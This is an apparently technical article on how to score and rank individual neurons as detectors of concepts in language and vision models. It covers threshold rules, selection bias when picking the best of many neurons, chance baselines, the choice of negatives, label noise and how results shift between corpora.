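The AUPRC that passed both tests treats the neuron's firing as the truth, so it isn't the average precision used to rank neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues rate the ranking version borderline because it failed the simulated extra-labels test on balanced data. That failure is harmless, because the metric still detects extra labels when the concept is rare. Doubling the labels changes a perfect score to 1/2 + p, where p is the original fraction of positives. At p = 0.5, every item becomes a positive and any neuron has perfect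 precision, but for rare concepts the score falls by almost half.

### What carries over to ranking neurons

These tests compare descriptions of a single neuron, whereas a ranking compares neurons for a single concept. The difference doesn't matter for F1 and MCC, because swapping prediction and truth leaves both scores unchanged. A neuron that fires on half the French tokens and nothing else has the same four counts as a perfect neuron scored against twice as many positive labels as it should be. Both measures therefore penalise neurons that are too narrow or too broad.

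AUROC's weakness also carries over, and it is more serious in a ranking. When French makes up 0.1% of the text, a neuron that fires on every French token and an equal number of other tokens has an AUROC of 0.9995, even though half of its firings are wrong. A neuron that fires on half the French tokens and nothing else has an AUROC of only 0.75. Ranking by AUROC will therefore put broad neurons first on rare concepts, although these two neurons have the same F1 and nearly the same MCC.

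Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient. Cosine similarity passes, but when they added 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition network, the metric's score for matching neurons with their concepts dropped from 0.90 to 0.04. The shift has no functional importance, since the next layer's bias could absorb it. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean, so the shift didn't affect it.

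### Neurons whose concept is known

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the metrics on neurons whose function is known, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier or for one token in GPT-2. They used each metric to score every pairing of a neuron with a concept, then calculated the AUPRC over all pairings to measure how well the metric ranked correct pairings above incorrect ones. An AUPRC of 1 means that every correct pairing scored higher than every incorrect one. Where a metric needed an activation cut-off, they chose it using 5% of the neurons and tested on the rest.

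| Score | Average of ten settings | GPT-2 Small | Bird-recognition network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson correlation, raw activations | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| AUPRC, with firing as the truth | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Difference of class means | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Average precision | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Correlation had the best average, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute partly to its keeping information that a cut-off discards. Its score of 0.88 therefore supports using correlation with raw activations, not MCC, which needs a cut-off just as F1 does. F1 was close behind on language, at 0.96 in GPT-2 Small and 0.99 in the larger GPT-2 XL. AUROC did best on the bird concepts, where imbalance was less of a problem because each concept applies to at least 5% of the images.

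This comparison is less relevant to ranking neurons for one concept, because it pools pairings from all the concepts. A score therefore does badly if its values aren't comparable between rare and common concepts. Average precision has this weakness, since even an unrelated neuron scores about p. That probably explains its worst result, 0.11 on an image classifier whose concepts ranged from single classes to broad categories. When the concept is fixed, the baseline is the same for every neuron, so the problem doesn't arise. The test units are also mostly output neurons, which are trained directly to respond to their concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons may behave differently.

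### Confirming neurons by recall

Some studies still rely on a single rate. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, labelled the 64 neurons in one layer of an image network trained on ten kinds of scene. For each proposed label, they retrieved up to 100 images from Google and used 80% of them to check it. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. This rule sets a minimum recall but doesn't limit false positives. Under it, 32 of the 64 neurons passed.

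Neuron 9, labelled "field", responded to 94% of its target images. The paper reports 75% for non-target activation but is inconsistent about what this measures. It defines this as how often a different neuron activates on the same field images, which would not measure how selective neuron 9 is. Its statistical test, however, compares field images with images retrieved for other labels. If the 75% refers to those other images, as the table of test results suggests, it is a false-positive rate.

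On that reading, with equal numbers of field and other images, neuron 9 would have an MCC of 0.26 and an F1 of 0.70, barely above the 0.67 for a neuron that fires on every image. If one image in thirty showed a field, both scores would be about 0.08. The "crosswalk" neuron has a lower recall, 81%, but fires on only 23% of images without a crosswalk. On balanced data, its F1 would be 0.79 and its MCC 0.58. It ranks above neuron 9 by F1 and MCC, but below it by recall.

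Sen Sarma and colleagues also applied the Mann–Whitney test, which takes the strength of the response into account, to the remaining 20% of the images. Its statistic is a rescaled AUROC, and 29 of the 32 neurons passed. Neuron 9 passed, with a median activation of 4.4 on field images and 1.4 on others, so a higher cut-off might have separated the two much better. Neuron 50, also confirmed as "field", failed with a p-value of 0.36. Its average activation was 1.15 on field images and 1.11 on everything else.

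## Thresholds, held-out data and picking the best of many neurons

F1 and MCC measure how well a neuron classifies a concept at one cut-off on one set of labelled text. Researchers using the same metric can rank the same neurons differently if they set cut-offs by different rules. The top neuron will usually look better than it is if they choose it and score it on the same text.

### Four threshold rules

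The simplest rule counts a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, as *SynthSAEBench* does. A second counts it as firing on a fixed share of tokens, such as the 5% with the highest activations. A third uses the cut-off from a logistic regression, as Gurnee and colleagues did. A fourth tries every cut-off and keeps the one that gives the neuron its highest F1 or MCC.

This example uses 20 passages, five of them French, and two invented neurons, D and E. Neuron D's activations are 9, 8, 7, 0 and 0 on the French passages, and 2, 1 and thirteen zeros on the others. Neuron E's are 9, 7, 6, 6 and 6 on the French passages, and 8, 5 and thirteen ones on the others. The fixed share is 15%, or three passages. The regression gives the two classes equal total weight, so its cut-off is about 1.6 for D and 4.6 for E.

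| Rule | D fires on | F1 of D | E fires on | F1 of E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above zero | 3 French, 2 others | 0.60 | all 20 passages | 0.40 |
| Top 15% | 3 French | 0.75 | 2 French, 1 other | 0.50 |
| Logistic regression | 3 French, 1 other | 0.67 | 5 French, 2 others | 0.83 |
| Best F1 | 3 French | 0.75 | 5 French, 1 other | 0.91 |

D ranks first under the first two rules and E under the last two. Maximising MCC instead of F1 gives the same cut-offs as the last row, where D has an MCC of 0.73 and E has an MCC of 0.88.

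The zero rule fails for E because E's activation never drops below 1, so E counts as firing on every input. The rule works better for units that are exactly zero most of the time, such as many sparse autoencoder latents, than for ordinary neurons, whose resting activation can be at any level.

With a fixed share α and a concept of prevalence p, F1 can be at most 2 × min(α, p) / (α + p), even for a neuron that ranks every positive above every negative. D reaches that limit in the example. For a concept in 0.1% of tokens and a share of 5%, the limit is 0.04. The rule also makes every neuron fire equally often, so ranking by F1 gives the same order as ranking by precision. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it is hard to find one share that works well for all neurons.

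Because of its class weights, the regression sets a cut-off for E that includes the non-French passage at 5, which the best cut-off excludes. With an unweighted regression, the neuron counts as firing where the fitted probability of French is above one half. Giving both classes equal total weight lowers that threshold to the prevalence of French, provided the fitted curve matches the data. For a concept in 1% of tokens, the neuron then counts as firing wherever the concept is more than 1% likely.

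The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of classifier. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports a test on 100,000 artificial examples where the best possible F1 was 0.675. The best classifier reached 0.580 with default cut-offs, but two of the classifiers reached 0.675 after their cut-offs were tuned.

### Where the best F1 cut-off lies

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier outputs calibrated probabilities, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the best achievable F1. Probabilities are calibrated when they match the actual frequencies, so that, for example, 30% of the items with a probability of 0.3 are positives.

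F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of firings and the number of positives. If lowering the cut-off slightly makes the neuron fire on 100 more tokens, a share s of them French, the numerator grows by 200s and the denominator by 100. A fraction rises when the ratio of the amount added to its numerator to the amount added to its denominator exceeds its current value, so F1 rises when 2s > F1, or s > F1/2. Lowering the cut-off therefore keeps raising F1 until the share of French among the newly added tokens falls to half of the F1 reached so far.

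The same reasoning applies to raw activations, which aren't probabilities, if we use the share of positives at each activation level. If a neuron's best F1 is 0.73, its cut-off belongs at the level where about 36% of tokens are French. If its best F1 is only 0.30, the cut-off belongs where 15% are French, so 85% of firings at that level are false alarms. Weak neurons therefore get lax cut-offs. Lipton and colleagues prove that a neuron with no information about the concept gets its best expected F1 by firing on everything. Tuning each neuron's cut-off thus gives every neuron an F1 of at least 2p / (1 + p) on the text used for tuning, while MCC has no such minimum.

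Lipton and colleagues found an extreme case when they assigned 26,853 subject terms to medical articles and tuned a cut-off for each term. The system tagged more than a third of the test documents with "Platypus". It had almost no information about platypuses, and the best F1 it could get for that term was about 0.0005.

They also show that the tuned cut-off is unreliable when the concept is rare. A useless classifier's top-ranked item is positive with probability p, the concept's prevalence. When it is positive, firing on that item alone gives a higher F1 than firing on everything, unless the dataset has more than about 1/p² items. For a concept in 0.1% of tokens, that is about a million tokens. These F1 values are tiny, so this won't put a useless neuron at the top of a list, but the chosen cut-off can land at the wrong end of the neuron's range.

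### Concepts in bands

All four rules assume that higher activations mean more of the concept. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a single cut-off can reach the highest possible F-measure if items with higher scores are always more likely to be positive. Some neurons may not meet this condition. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, argue that one neuron can respond to several concepts, each within its own band of activation. Their method, NeuronLens, sets the band for a topic at 2.5 standard deviations either side of the neuron's average activation on text about that topic. Their "neurons" are single numbers in the hidden state, mostly from a late layer, rather than feed-forward neurons.

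One of their examples is neuron 1525 in Llama-3.2-3B, which they tested on news articles about world affairs, sports, business, and science and technology. Articles near the middle of one band are about chips and processors. Those near the upper edge mix technology with business, and those near the lower edge mix it with sports or world news. Another language model identified these themes after being given each article's position in the band, so the example is more an illustration of the idea than a test of it.

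A neuron that separates a concept well can still score badly if the concept's activations fall in a middle band. Suppose there are 25 articles on each of the four topics, and a neuron's activation is between 2 and 4 on every technology article, above 4 on every business article and below 2 on the rest. The band from 2 to 4 picks out the technology articles without error. The best one-sided cut-off labels everything above 2 as technology, which gives an F1 of 0.67 and an MCC of 0.58. Scores that don't use a threshold are also low, with an AUROC of 0.67 and an average precision of 0.32.

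One remedy is to measure how far the neuron's activation is from the centre of the band and apply a single cut-off to that distance. But the centre is one more number to fit for each neuron, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

How often this matters depends on how far apart the bands are. A band of 2.5 standard deviations on each side covers about 99% of a normal distribution, so two equally wide bands are separate only if their centres are at least five standard deviations apart, and most are closer than that. For Llama on the news articles, Haider and colleagues report that 28% of the topic pairs they compared overlapped by more than 75%, and 18% by less than 25%. In BERT, which they had trained on the task, the figures were 13% and 52%.

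They also zeroed 30% of the neurons in Llama's layer, either always or only when the activation was inside the target topic's band. Accuracy on the target topic fell by about 93 percentage points in both cases. Accuracy on the other three topics fell by 66 points when the neurons were always zeroed and by 48 when they were zeroed only inside the band. The bands separate the topics to some extent, but zeroing inside one still greatly reduces accuracy on the others.

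### Why the best neuron scores too high

A neuron's score on a finite sample depends partly on luck, so picking the highest score favours lucky neurons. Suppose a model has 12,000 neurons, about as many as Pythia 70M, and each fires on 60 labelled tokens. Suppose also that each has a true precision of 0.50, meaning its precision on an unlimited amount of the same kind of text. The observed precisions will vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.065. If the neurons' errors are independent, the highest observed precision will typically be about 0.75. On new text, that neuron's precision would be about 0.50.

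In a real model some neurons classify the concept better than others, so the top-ranked neuron usually comes first partly because it is good and partly by chance. Its score overestimates its performance most when many neurons are about equally good and each fires on few labelled tokens.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score can be from its true value. For accuracy on n independently drawn items, the error stays below

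r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with a probability of at least 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 gives a 95% margin. The formula also works for other scores if n is replaced by an effective sample size. Precision depends only on the items on which the neuron fires, so its n is the number of firings. The n for recall is the number of positives. For IoU it is the number of items that are positives, firings or both, and for AUROC it is p(1 − p) times the number of items.

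Yan and colleagues search for the best concept for a given neuron in an image model. To cover the whole search, they divide δ by the number of concepts. By the union bound, if each of m scores has at most a δ/m chance of being off by more than the margin, the chance that any of them is off by that much is at most δ. The same argument applies to a search for the best neuron for a given concept, with m as the number of neurons.

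The table applies it to 50,000 tokens, 50 of which contain the concept. The neuron fires on 60 tokens, including 40 of those 50.

| Score | Effective sample | 95% margin, one neuron | 95% margin, best of 12,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| IoU | 70 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Precision | 60 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 50 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| AUROC | 50 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The neuron's observed precision is 0.67. If someone picked it before looking at the data, its true precision is probably between 0.49 and 0.84. If it was the best of 12,000 neurons, each with 60 firings, the bound guarantees only that its true precision is above 0.34. IoU determines F1, so the margins for IoU convert directly into margins for F1. The observed F1 is 0.73, with a range of 0.58 to 0.85 if the neuron was chosen in advance and 0.42 to 0.93 if it was the best of 12,000.

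Fifty thousand tokens can be too few, because nearly all of them lack the concept and don't activate the neuron, and such tokens contribute only to accuracy. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept with a prevalence of 0.1% and found that AUROC and recall converged much more slowly than precision and IoU. But their simulated neuron fired on 5% of the items, so precision was calculated from 50 times as many items as recall. Precision loses this advantage when the neuron fires about as rarely as the concept occurs, as the table shows.

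Searching more neurons widens the margin on precision much less than having too few firings does, because the margin depends on m only through its logarithm. With 60 firings, going from 12,000 neurons to the 524,288 in Pythia 6.9B raises the margin from 0.33 to 0.37. Trying 20 cut-offs on each of the 12,000 neurons has about the same effect. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take about 2,600 firings for the best of 12,000 neurons and about 740 for a single neuron chosen in advance.

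These margins can be wider than necessary because the bound covers the worst case, including 12,000 neurons that all make different errors. In the invented example above, the overestimate was 0.25, not 0.33. But the formula also assumes that the items are independent, and the margins are too narrow when they aren't. If the 60 firings all come from one French speech, they provide much less evidence than 60 independent firings would.

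### Choosing on one split and scoring on another

The usual remedy is to divide the labelled text in two. The researcher uses one part to choose the neuron, its cut-off, the pooling method and whether high or low activations signal the concept, and holds out the other part only to score the result. Oikarinen and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating a neuron explanation on separate data from the data used to produce it. With 60 firings on the held-out text, the margin for a single neuron returns to 0.18. If the researcher tests the top ten neurons on the held-out text and reports the best one, some of the bias returns, and the margin is 0.22.

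The split should be by document, not by token or sentence. Suppose one parliamentary debate mentions the same French politician forty times and a neuron fires on his name. If tokens are assigned at random, his name appears in both parts and the neuron passes the held-out test. It fails if each debate is kept whole, because his name then appears in only one part. Even a careful split of one collection can't show how the neuron behaves on other kinds of text.

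The cut-off should carry over to the held-out text as an activation value. Under the fixed-share rule, taking the top 5% again there would move the cut-off to suit the new text, and the score would no longer describe a fixed detector.

### Chance levels and random models

A held-out score still needs a baseline. One option is to shuffle the labels, rerun the entire search and record the best score. Repeating this 999 times gives a distribution of best scores for meaningless labels. If the real best score is higher than all of them, a score that high would occur by chance in at most one in a thousand searches. Each repeat has to redo every step of the real search, including the choice of cut-offs. The comparison then accounts for the number of neurons, the similarities between them and the floor under F1.

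One can estimate the chance level for MCC by hand if neither the concept nor the firing is rare. The MCC of an unrelated neuron on n independent passages has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the highest MCC among 12,000 such neurons will be nearly four standard deviations above zero. That is about 0.12 with 1,000 passages and 0.39 with 100, so a best MCC of 0.4 on 100 passages is no evidence that the neuron detects the concept.

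When a label applies to a whole document, shuffling should move labels between documents. For labels on single words, such as "verb", giving each distinct word a random label, as Hewitt and Liang do, is a harder test than shuffling.

Statistical corrections for multiple comparisons serve the same purpose. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) looks for sparse autoencoder latents in GPT-2 Small that differ between the model's failures and successes at completing a sentence with the right name. It tests 24,576 latents and applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/24,576 (about two in a million), the next below 0.05/24,575, and so on. This limits the chance of even one false finding. The paper uses this correction rather than a more lenient one because someone has to read and interpret every latent that passes.

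The lenient alternative limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this by making a knockoff of each latent, an artificial copy that keeps the latent's correlations with other latents but has no further connection to the label. The number of knockoffs that do well is used to estimate how many real latents did well by chance. The paper reports 129 findings at a rate of 10%, so about 13 could be false. The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the study, and the share in any one study may be higher.

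None of these methods can show whether the model learned anything about the concept. Shuffling breaks every link between text and label, including links that don't depend on anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper describes a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. On 300 film reviews, several directions in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the 5% significance level. According to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove those results. But a probe trained on the same activations also predicted the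 sentiment of reviews it hadn't seen with better than trivial accuracy, and the correction doesn't remove that result.

As a remedy, *Dead Salmons* proposes running the same analysis on a model with the same architecture and random weights. If the best neuron for French has a held-out F1 of 0.90 in the trained model and 0.80 in the random one, training accounts for only a small part of the score. A fairly high baseline wouldn't be surprising, because Wilam's probes did well on a code model with random weights. *Dead Salmons* also suggests partial versions of the test, such as randomising one block, rotating a layer's activations at random, or using an early training checkpoint. The random mixtures of neurons that Gurnee and colleagues tried are a test of this kind.

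Random sets of components from the trained model are a weaker baseline, but they can show whether a result is unusual. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a model that classifies sprays of particles. Six chosen attention heads out of 16, with the others switched off, reached an AUROC of 0.953. The average for 200 random sets of six was 0.869, but eight of those sets did at least as well as the chosen one. The paper concludes that its set is better than most but not unique. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), which calls random sets of equal size common practice, averages over ten of them. Ten sets give a reasonable average but can't show that a result is rarer than about one in eleven. In a ranking, the average random neuron is also too weak a baseline for the top neuron, which was selected as the best of thousands.

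### How stable the ranking is

A neuron can pass all these tests and its exact rank can still depend on the sample. Yan and colleagues measure this kind of instability with a bootstrap. They draw 100 new datasets of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They search for the best concept on each dataset and count how often each concept is chosen. Then they add concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs, and report that set instead of a single best concept.

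The results vary by model. With Network Dissection, which uses IoU, a neuron's most frequent concept ranked first in 91% of the runs on average in a vision transformer, 79% in ResNet-50 and 28% in ConvNeXt-Base. Covering 90% of the runs took an average of 1.3, 2.1 and 7.0 concepts respectively. A single concept reported for a typical ConvNeXt neuron would therefore mostly reflect which images were in the dataset.

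Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The bound assumes that the right concept is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than every other by a fixed margin. The second assumption is hard to check, and it fails when two concepts fit about equally well, which is the case where it matters most. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same images, so an unlucky dataset affects every run. The experiments measure how stable the winners are, but not how often the sets contain the right concept.

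To apply the bootstrap to neurons, a researcher would resample whole documents, score every neuron again and record its rank each time. Reporting that a neuron was in the top ten in 90 of 100 resamples is more useful than reporting that it ranked third. The model doesn't have to process the text again, because the activations stay the same. In one of Yan and colleagues' tests, 100 resamples added only about 30% to the running time.

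The bootstrap can't replace the held-out split. On average a resample contains about 63% of the original documents, so a neuron that scored well by chance on the original documents will also score well on most of the resamples. Its rank can therefore be very stable across resamples even though its score is too high.

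## Which text the neuron is scored on

A held-out split guards against neurons that score well by chance, but it can't show how a neuron responds to kinds of text missing from the labelled data, because both parts of the split lack them. Quirke and colleagues, for example, scored neurons on German and English text. On such text, a neuron that fires on everything except English gets the same F1 as one that fires only on German. The held-out score accurately measures how well a neuron separates German from English, but not whether it also fires on Dutch. Collecting ten times as much German and English text would shrink the margin of error without fixing this.

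### Choosing the negatives

The negative examples determine which other concepts a high-scoring neuron might be responding to instead. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the negatives are the names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron that fires on anything political, including "The Democratic Party", will score well. If they are random tokens, a neuron that fires on any person's name will score well, because few random tokens are names.

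The table gives the F1 that three idealised neurons would have on 100 politicians' names and various negatives if none of the random tokens were a name or a political term.

| Negatives | Politician neuron | Politics neuron | Person neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 names of other people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 100 random tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 political terms that aren't names | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
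| all 300 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Only the combined set puts the politician neuron alone at the top, and even then the scores depend on the mix of negatives. With 890 random tokens and 10 political terms, the politics neuron has ten false positives, and its F1 rises back to 0.95. Computing a separate false-positive rate for each kind of negative avoids this dependence, because the politics neuron fires on none of the random tokens and all of the political terms, however many of each the set contains.

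In their data, Gurnee and colleagues chose negatives differently for different concepts. For verb tense, every negative is also a verb, so a neuron for verbs in general can't be mistaken for a past-tense neuron. For the numerators of fractions, half the negatives are tokens from denominators and half are random. Their occupation data cover six groups of people, so the negatives for politicians are actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers. By their own argument, a neuron for politics in general could be mistaken for a politician neuron. Each name also comes at the end of a passage of up to 128 tokens, and the text before a politician's name is often about politics, which can also make such a neuron fire.

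### Three high scores that misled

The negatives in the compound-word data are all difficult ones, which pair one of the compound's two words with a different word. Gurnee and colleagues also left out pairs in which either word strongly predicts the other, so that the task wouldn't be trivial. For each compound, they found many neurons that separated the passages almost perfectly.

The missing negatives were phrases that contain neither word. It took activations on 300 million tokens from the Pile to show how polysemantic these neurons are. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M, for instance, fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Raising the cut-off wouldn't necessarily help, because some unrelated phrases activate the "social security" neurons more strongly than "social security" does. (Adding several such neurons together does separate the compound from other phrases.)

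The neuron for titles of scientific papers had the opposite problem. Nearly all of its activations outside titles are on section headings, but the negatives used to score it included too few headings to affect the score. They were ordinary non-title tokens, nearly all from body text.

A hypothetical example shows how its F1 could exceed 0.95 when titles made up less than half of its activations. Suppose a paper has 1,024 tokens, with 12 in its title and 12 in its section headings, and a neuron fires on exactly those 24. Over the whole paper, its precision for titles is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. Suppose the neuron is instead scored on a labelled set in which 26% of the tokens are from titles, the share of positives in the study's LaTeX collection, and the rest are random non-title tokens. Headings make up only 1.2% of these negatives, so precision rises to 0.97 and F1 to 0.98.

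A plot of raw counts exposed the error. A plot that scales titles and non-titles to the same total area makes the heading activations look like a negligible tail, but they outnumber the title activations.

For athletes, the data cover players of five sports, and the negatives for each sport are the players of the other four. The probes use only the surname, so the negatives don't include team names or equipment. Most of the neurons were sport neurons, which became clear only from each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. To tell the ice hockey neuron from a Canada neuron, the data would have needed Canadians who don't play hockey.

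The token averages worked for athletes because words such as team names activate a sport neuron wherever they occur. They would work less well for a compound-word neuron. "Factors" usually follows some word other than "prime", so its average activation could be low even if the neuron fires strongly whenever "factors" follows "prime".

### Pooling over passages

Pooling can hide the difference between a concept and one of its parts, even when the negatives are well chosen. Suppose every French passage has 500 tokens, of which about 120 are nouns. A French neuron activates at 1 on every French token, while a French-noun neuron activates at 4 on the nouns and 0 on other tokens. Their averages over a passage are 1 and about 0.96. If both stay at 0 on other languages, a cut-off of 0.5 gives both a perfect F1 on passages. When they are scored on single tokens, the noun neuron has a recall of 0.24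 and an F1 of 0.39.

Even a neuron that responds only to the word "dans" would get a perfect score if the word appeared in every French passage and nowhere else. Taking the maximum instead of the mean doesn't solve this, and it adds another error, because a single French name in an English speech can mark the whole speech as French.

Researchers still have good reason to pool, because they don't know in advance where in a passage a neuron will fire. Gurnee and colleagues mention earlier work on factual recall suggesting that feed-forward neurons matter most at the last token of a multi-token name. Scoring one random token per passage could miss such a neuron. Pooling is therefore useful for finding candidates, which then need checking token by token.

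### Labels made by a program or a language model

Labels also contain mistakes, especially if a program assigns them. For the programming-language data, Gurnee and colleagues labelled files with a code-recognition package and kept only those on which its confidence was above 90%. This removes many wrong labels, but probably many difficult files too, so the scores describe files that are easy to recognise. Each label also covers a whole file, including any licence and comments, so they skipped the first 50 tokens to avoid some of this text. Accuracy was still lowest for HTML and XML, which they attribute to the amount of plain text in those files.

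A language model can label concepts that are harder to define, such as sarcasm, but its mistakes can lower or raise a neuron's score. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sentences are sarcastic, and the model correctly marks 90 of them but also marks 198 of the other 9,900. It is right about 98% of the sentences. Measured against the model's labels, a neuron that fires on exactly the 100 sarcastic sentences has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 198 false negatives, so its F1 is 0.46 and its MCC is 0.52. F1 and MCC stay the same when predictions and labels are swapped, so these are also the model's own scores against the correct labels.

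For MCC, there is a simple rule for neurons that aren't perfect:

MCC against the labels = MCC against the truth × the labeller's MCC against the truth

The rule holds if the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the neuron's, both among the sarcastic sentences and among the rest. A neuron with a true MCC of 0.80 would score about 0.42 here. Such mistakes multiply every neuron's MCC by the same number, so they lower the scores but don't change the ranking, apart from sampling error.

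Labelling mistakes are more serious when they match what a neuron fires on. Suppose the labeller marks a sentence as sarcastic whenever it contains "Oh, great", and one neuron fires on that phrase. The neuron fires on exactly the 288 marked sentences and gets an F1 of 1.00, although its F1 against correct labels would be 0.46. It would rank above a neuron that detects sarcasm perfectly. Held-out text doesn't help if the same model labels it.

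Checking the labels by hand can reveal the problem, but only if the check includes sentences where the neuron matches the labels. The phrase neuron always matches them, so a review limited to mismatches would find nothing. A random sample of its apparent true positives would show that fewer than a third are sarcastic.

### Concepts that occur together

A neuron can also score well by tracking a concept that often occurs with the target concept. Suppose half the sentences in a labelled set are about science, half have a positive tone, and the correlation between the two labels is 0.9. Neuron P fires on exactly the positive sentences. As a detector of science, it has an MCC of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.95. Neuron S responds to science but makes some mistakes unrelated to tone, and has an MCC of 0.80. P ranks first, including on a held-out part of the same set. On text where tone and topic are unrelated,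 P's MCC would be 0 and its F1 0.50, while S would still have an MCC of 0.80.

Mueller and colleagues tested for this problem in a study released in December 2025 and presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They generated sentences from a grammar that controls voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The full training set has 382,884 sentences and the test set has 1,007. They raised the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1 across versions of the training data, but kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test set.

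Their score is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept, they picked the unit that correlated best on the training sentences, then measured its correlation on the test sentences. They did this for several types of sparse autoencoder and for single numbers in the hidden state, in the middle layers of Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they trained linear probes on the whole hidden state.

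The probes and one type of autoencoder held fairly steady until the training correlation reached 0.5. Above that, most methods, including the probes, got worse. An autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of sentences held steady until the correlation reached 1, when the training data contain no examples that could separate the two concepts. Results were similar when Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, and the probes got sharply worse from a correlation of 0.9. The paper plots these declines but doesn't give numbers for them.

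Probes trained on uncorrelated sentences were nearly perfect on their own concept and at chance on the others, so the models could represent the concepts separately. But the autoencoders learned their latents from the correlated sentences, so their scores could fall either because the latents were worse or because the selection was worse. The labelled set doesn't change the neurons in an already trained language model, so it can only make the selection worse.

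A correlation of 0.5 isn't a safe limit for neurons either. By the multiplication rule, a neuron that perfectly detects the wrong concept gets an MCC of 0.5 at that correlation, so it outranks a neuron that detects the right concept with an MCC of 0.4.

Mueller and colleagues also found that when a probe could use only a few units, choosing those with the largest weights in a full probe worked better than choosing those with the largest difference of means. One possible reason is that a full probe can compare neurons on the few sentences where one concept appears without another, whereas the difference of means scores each neuron separately.

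In the uncorrelated test set, science is no longer linked to positive sentiment, but each concept is still linked to the grammar's vocabulary because both sets use the same lists of phrases. A unit that recognises only a few of the negative verbs, such as "condemns" and "rejects", could pass as a detector of negative sentiment.

With natural text, a researcher can score the neuron separately on the positive sentences and on the rest. Neuron P fires on every sentence in one group and on none in the other, so it can't distinguish science from other topics within either. This method works only if there are enough sentences that are about science but not positive, and enough that are positive but not about science. In 1,000 sentences with a correlation of 0.9, there are only about 25 of each.

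### The same neuron in different corpora

The apparent meaning of a neuron can change completely from one collection of text to another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took various neurons and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each one in each of four corpora. The corpora contained 624,712 sentences in total and consisted of questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections described events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

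Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the corpora.

They also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the top sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another. Each corpus also occupies a different region and contains its own kind of sentence.

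These "neurons" are the 768 numbers in BERT's final hidden state for a special token at the start of the sentence. Gurnee and colleagues would expect such numbers to have mixed meanings, because no non-linearity acts on each one separately. But neuron 111, the feed-forward neuron that fires on "prime factors", shows a similar effect. When they searched 10 billion tokens instead of 300 million, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone reading only those examples would miss nearly everything else that activates the neuron.

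One of Bolukbasi and colleagues' measurements uses more than the top ten sentences, though they didn't compute F1 or MCC. For pairs of a neuron and a word, they checked whether the word became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 27% of pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% of pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in both, roughly twice the share expected if the two corpora were unrelated. So some associations carry over, but most don't.

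A classification score can change just as much. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of questions about songs and 80% of sentences that begin with a date. Two corpora each contain 1,000 sentences, 50 of them questions about songs. The first has 5 sentences that begin with a date, and the neuron's F1 for songs is 0.91. The second has 200, and the F1 is 0.35. Recall is 0.90 in both, so the change comes entirely from precision.

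Cut-offs may not carry over from one corpus to another either. In 62% of comparisons between two corpora, the range of a neuron's ten highest activations in one corpus didn't overlap with the range of its ten highest in the other. If a cut-off is set near the top of the neuron's range in one corpus, its activations in the other might never reach it.

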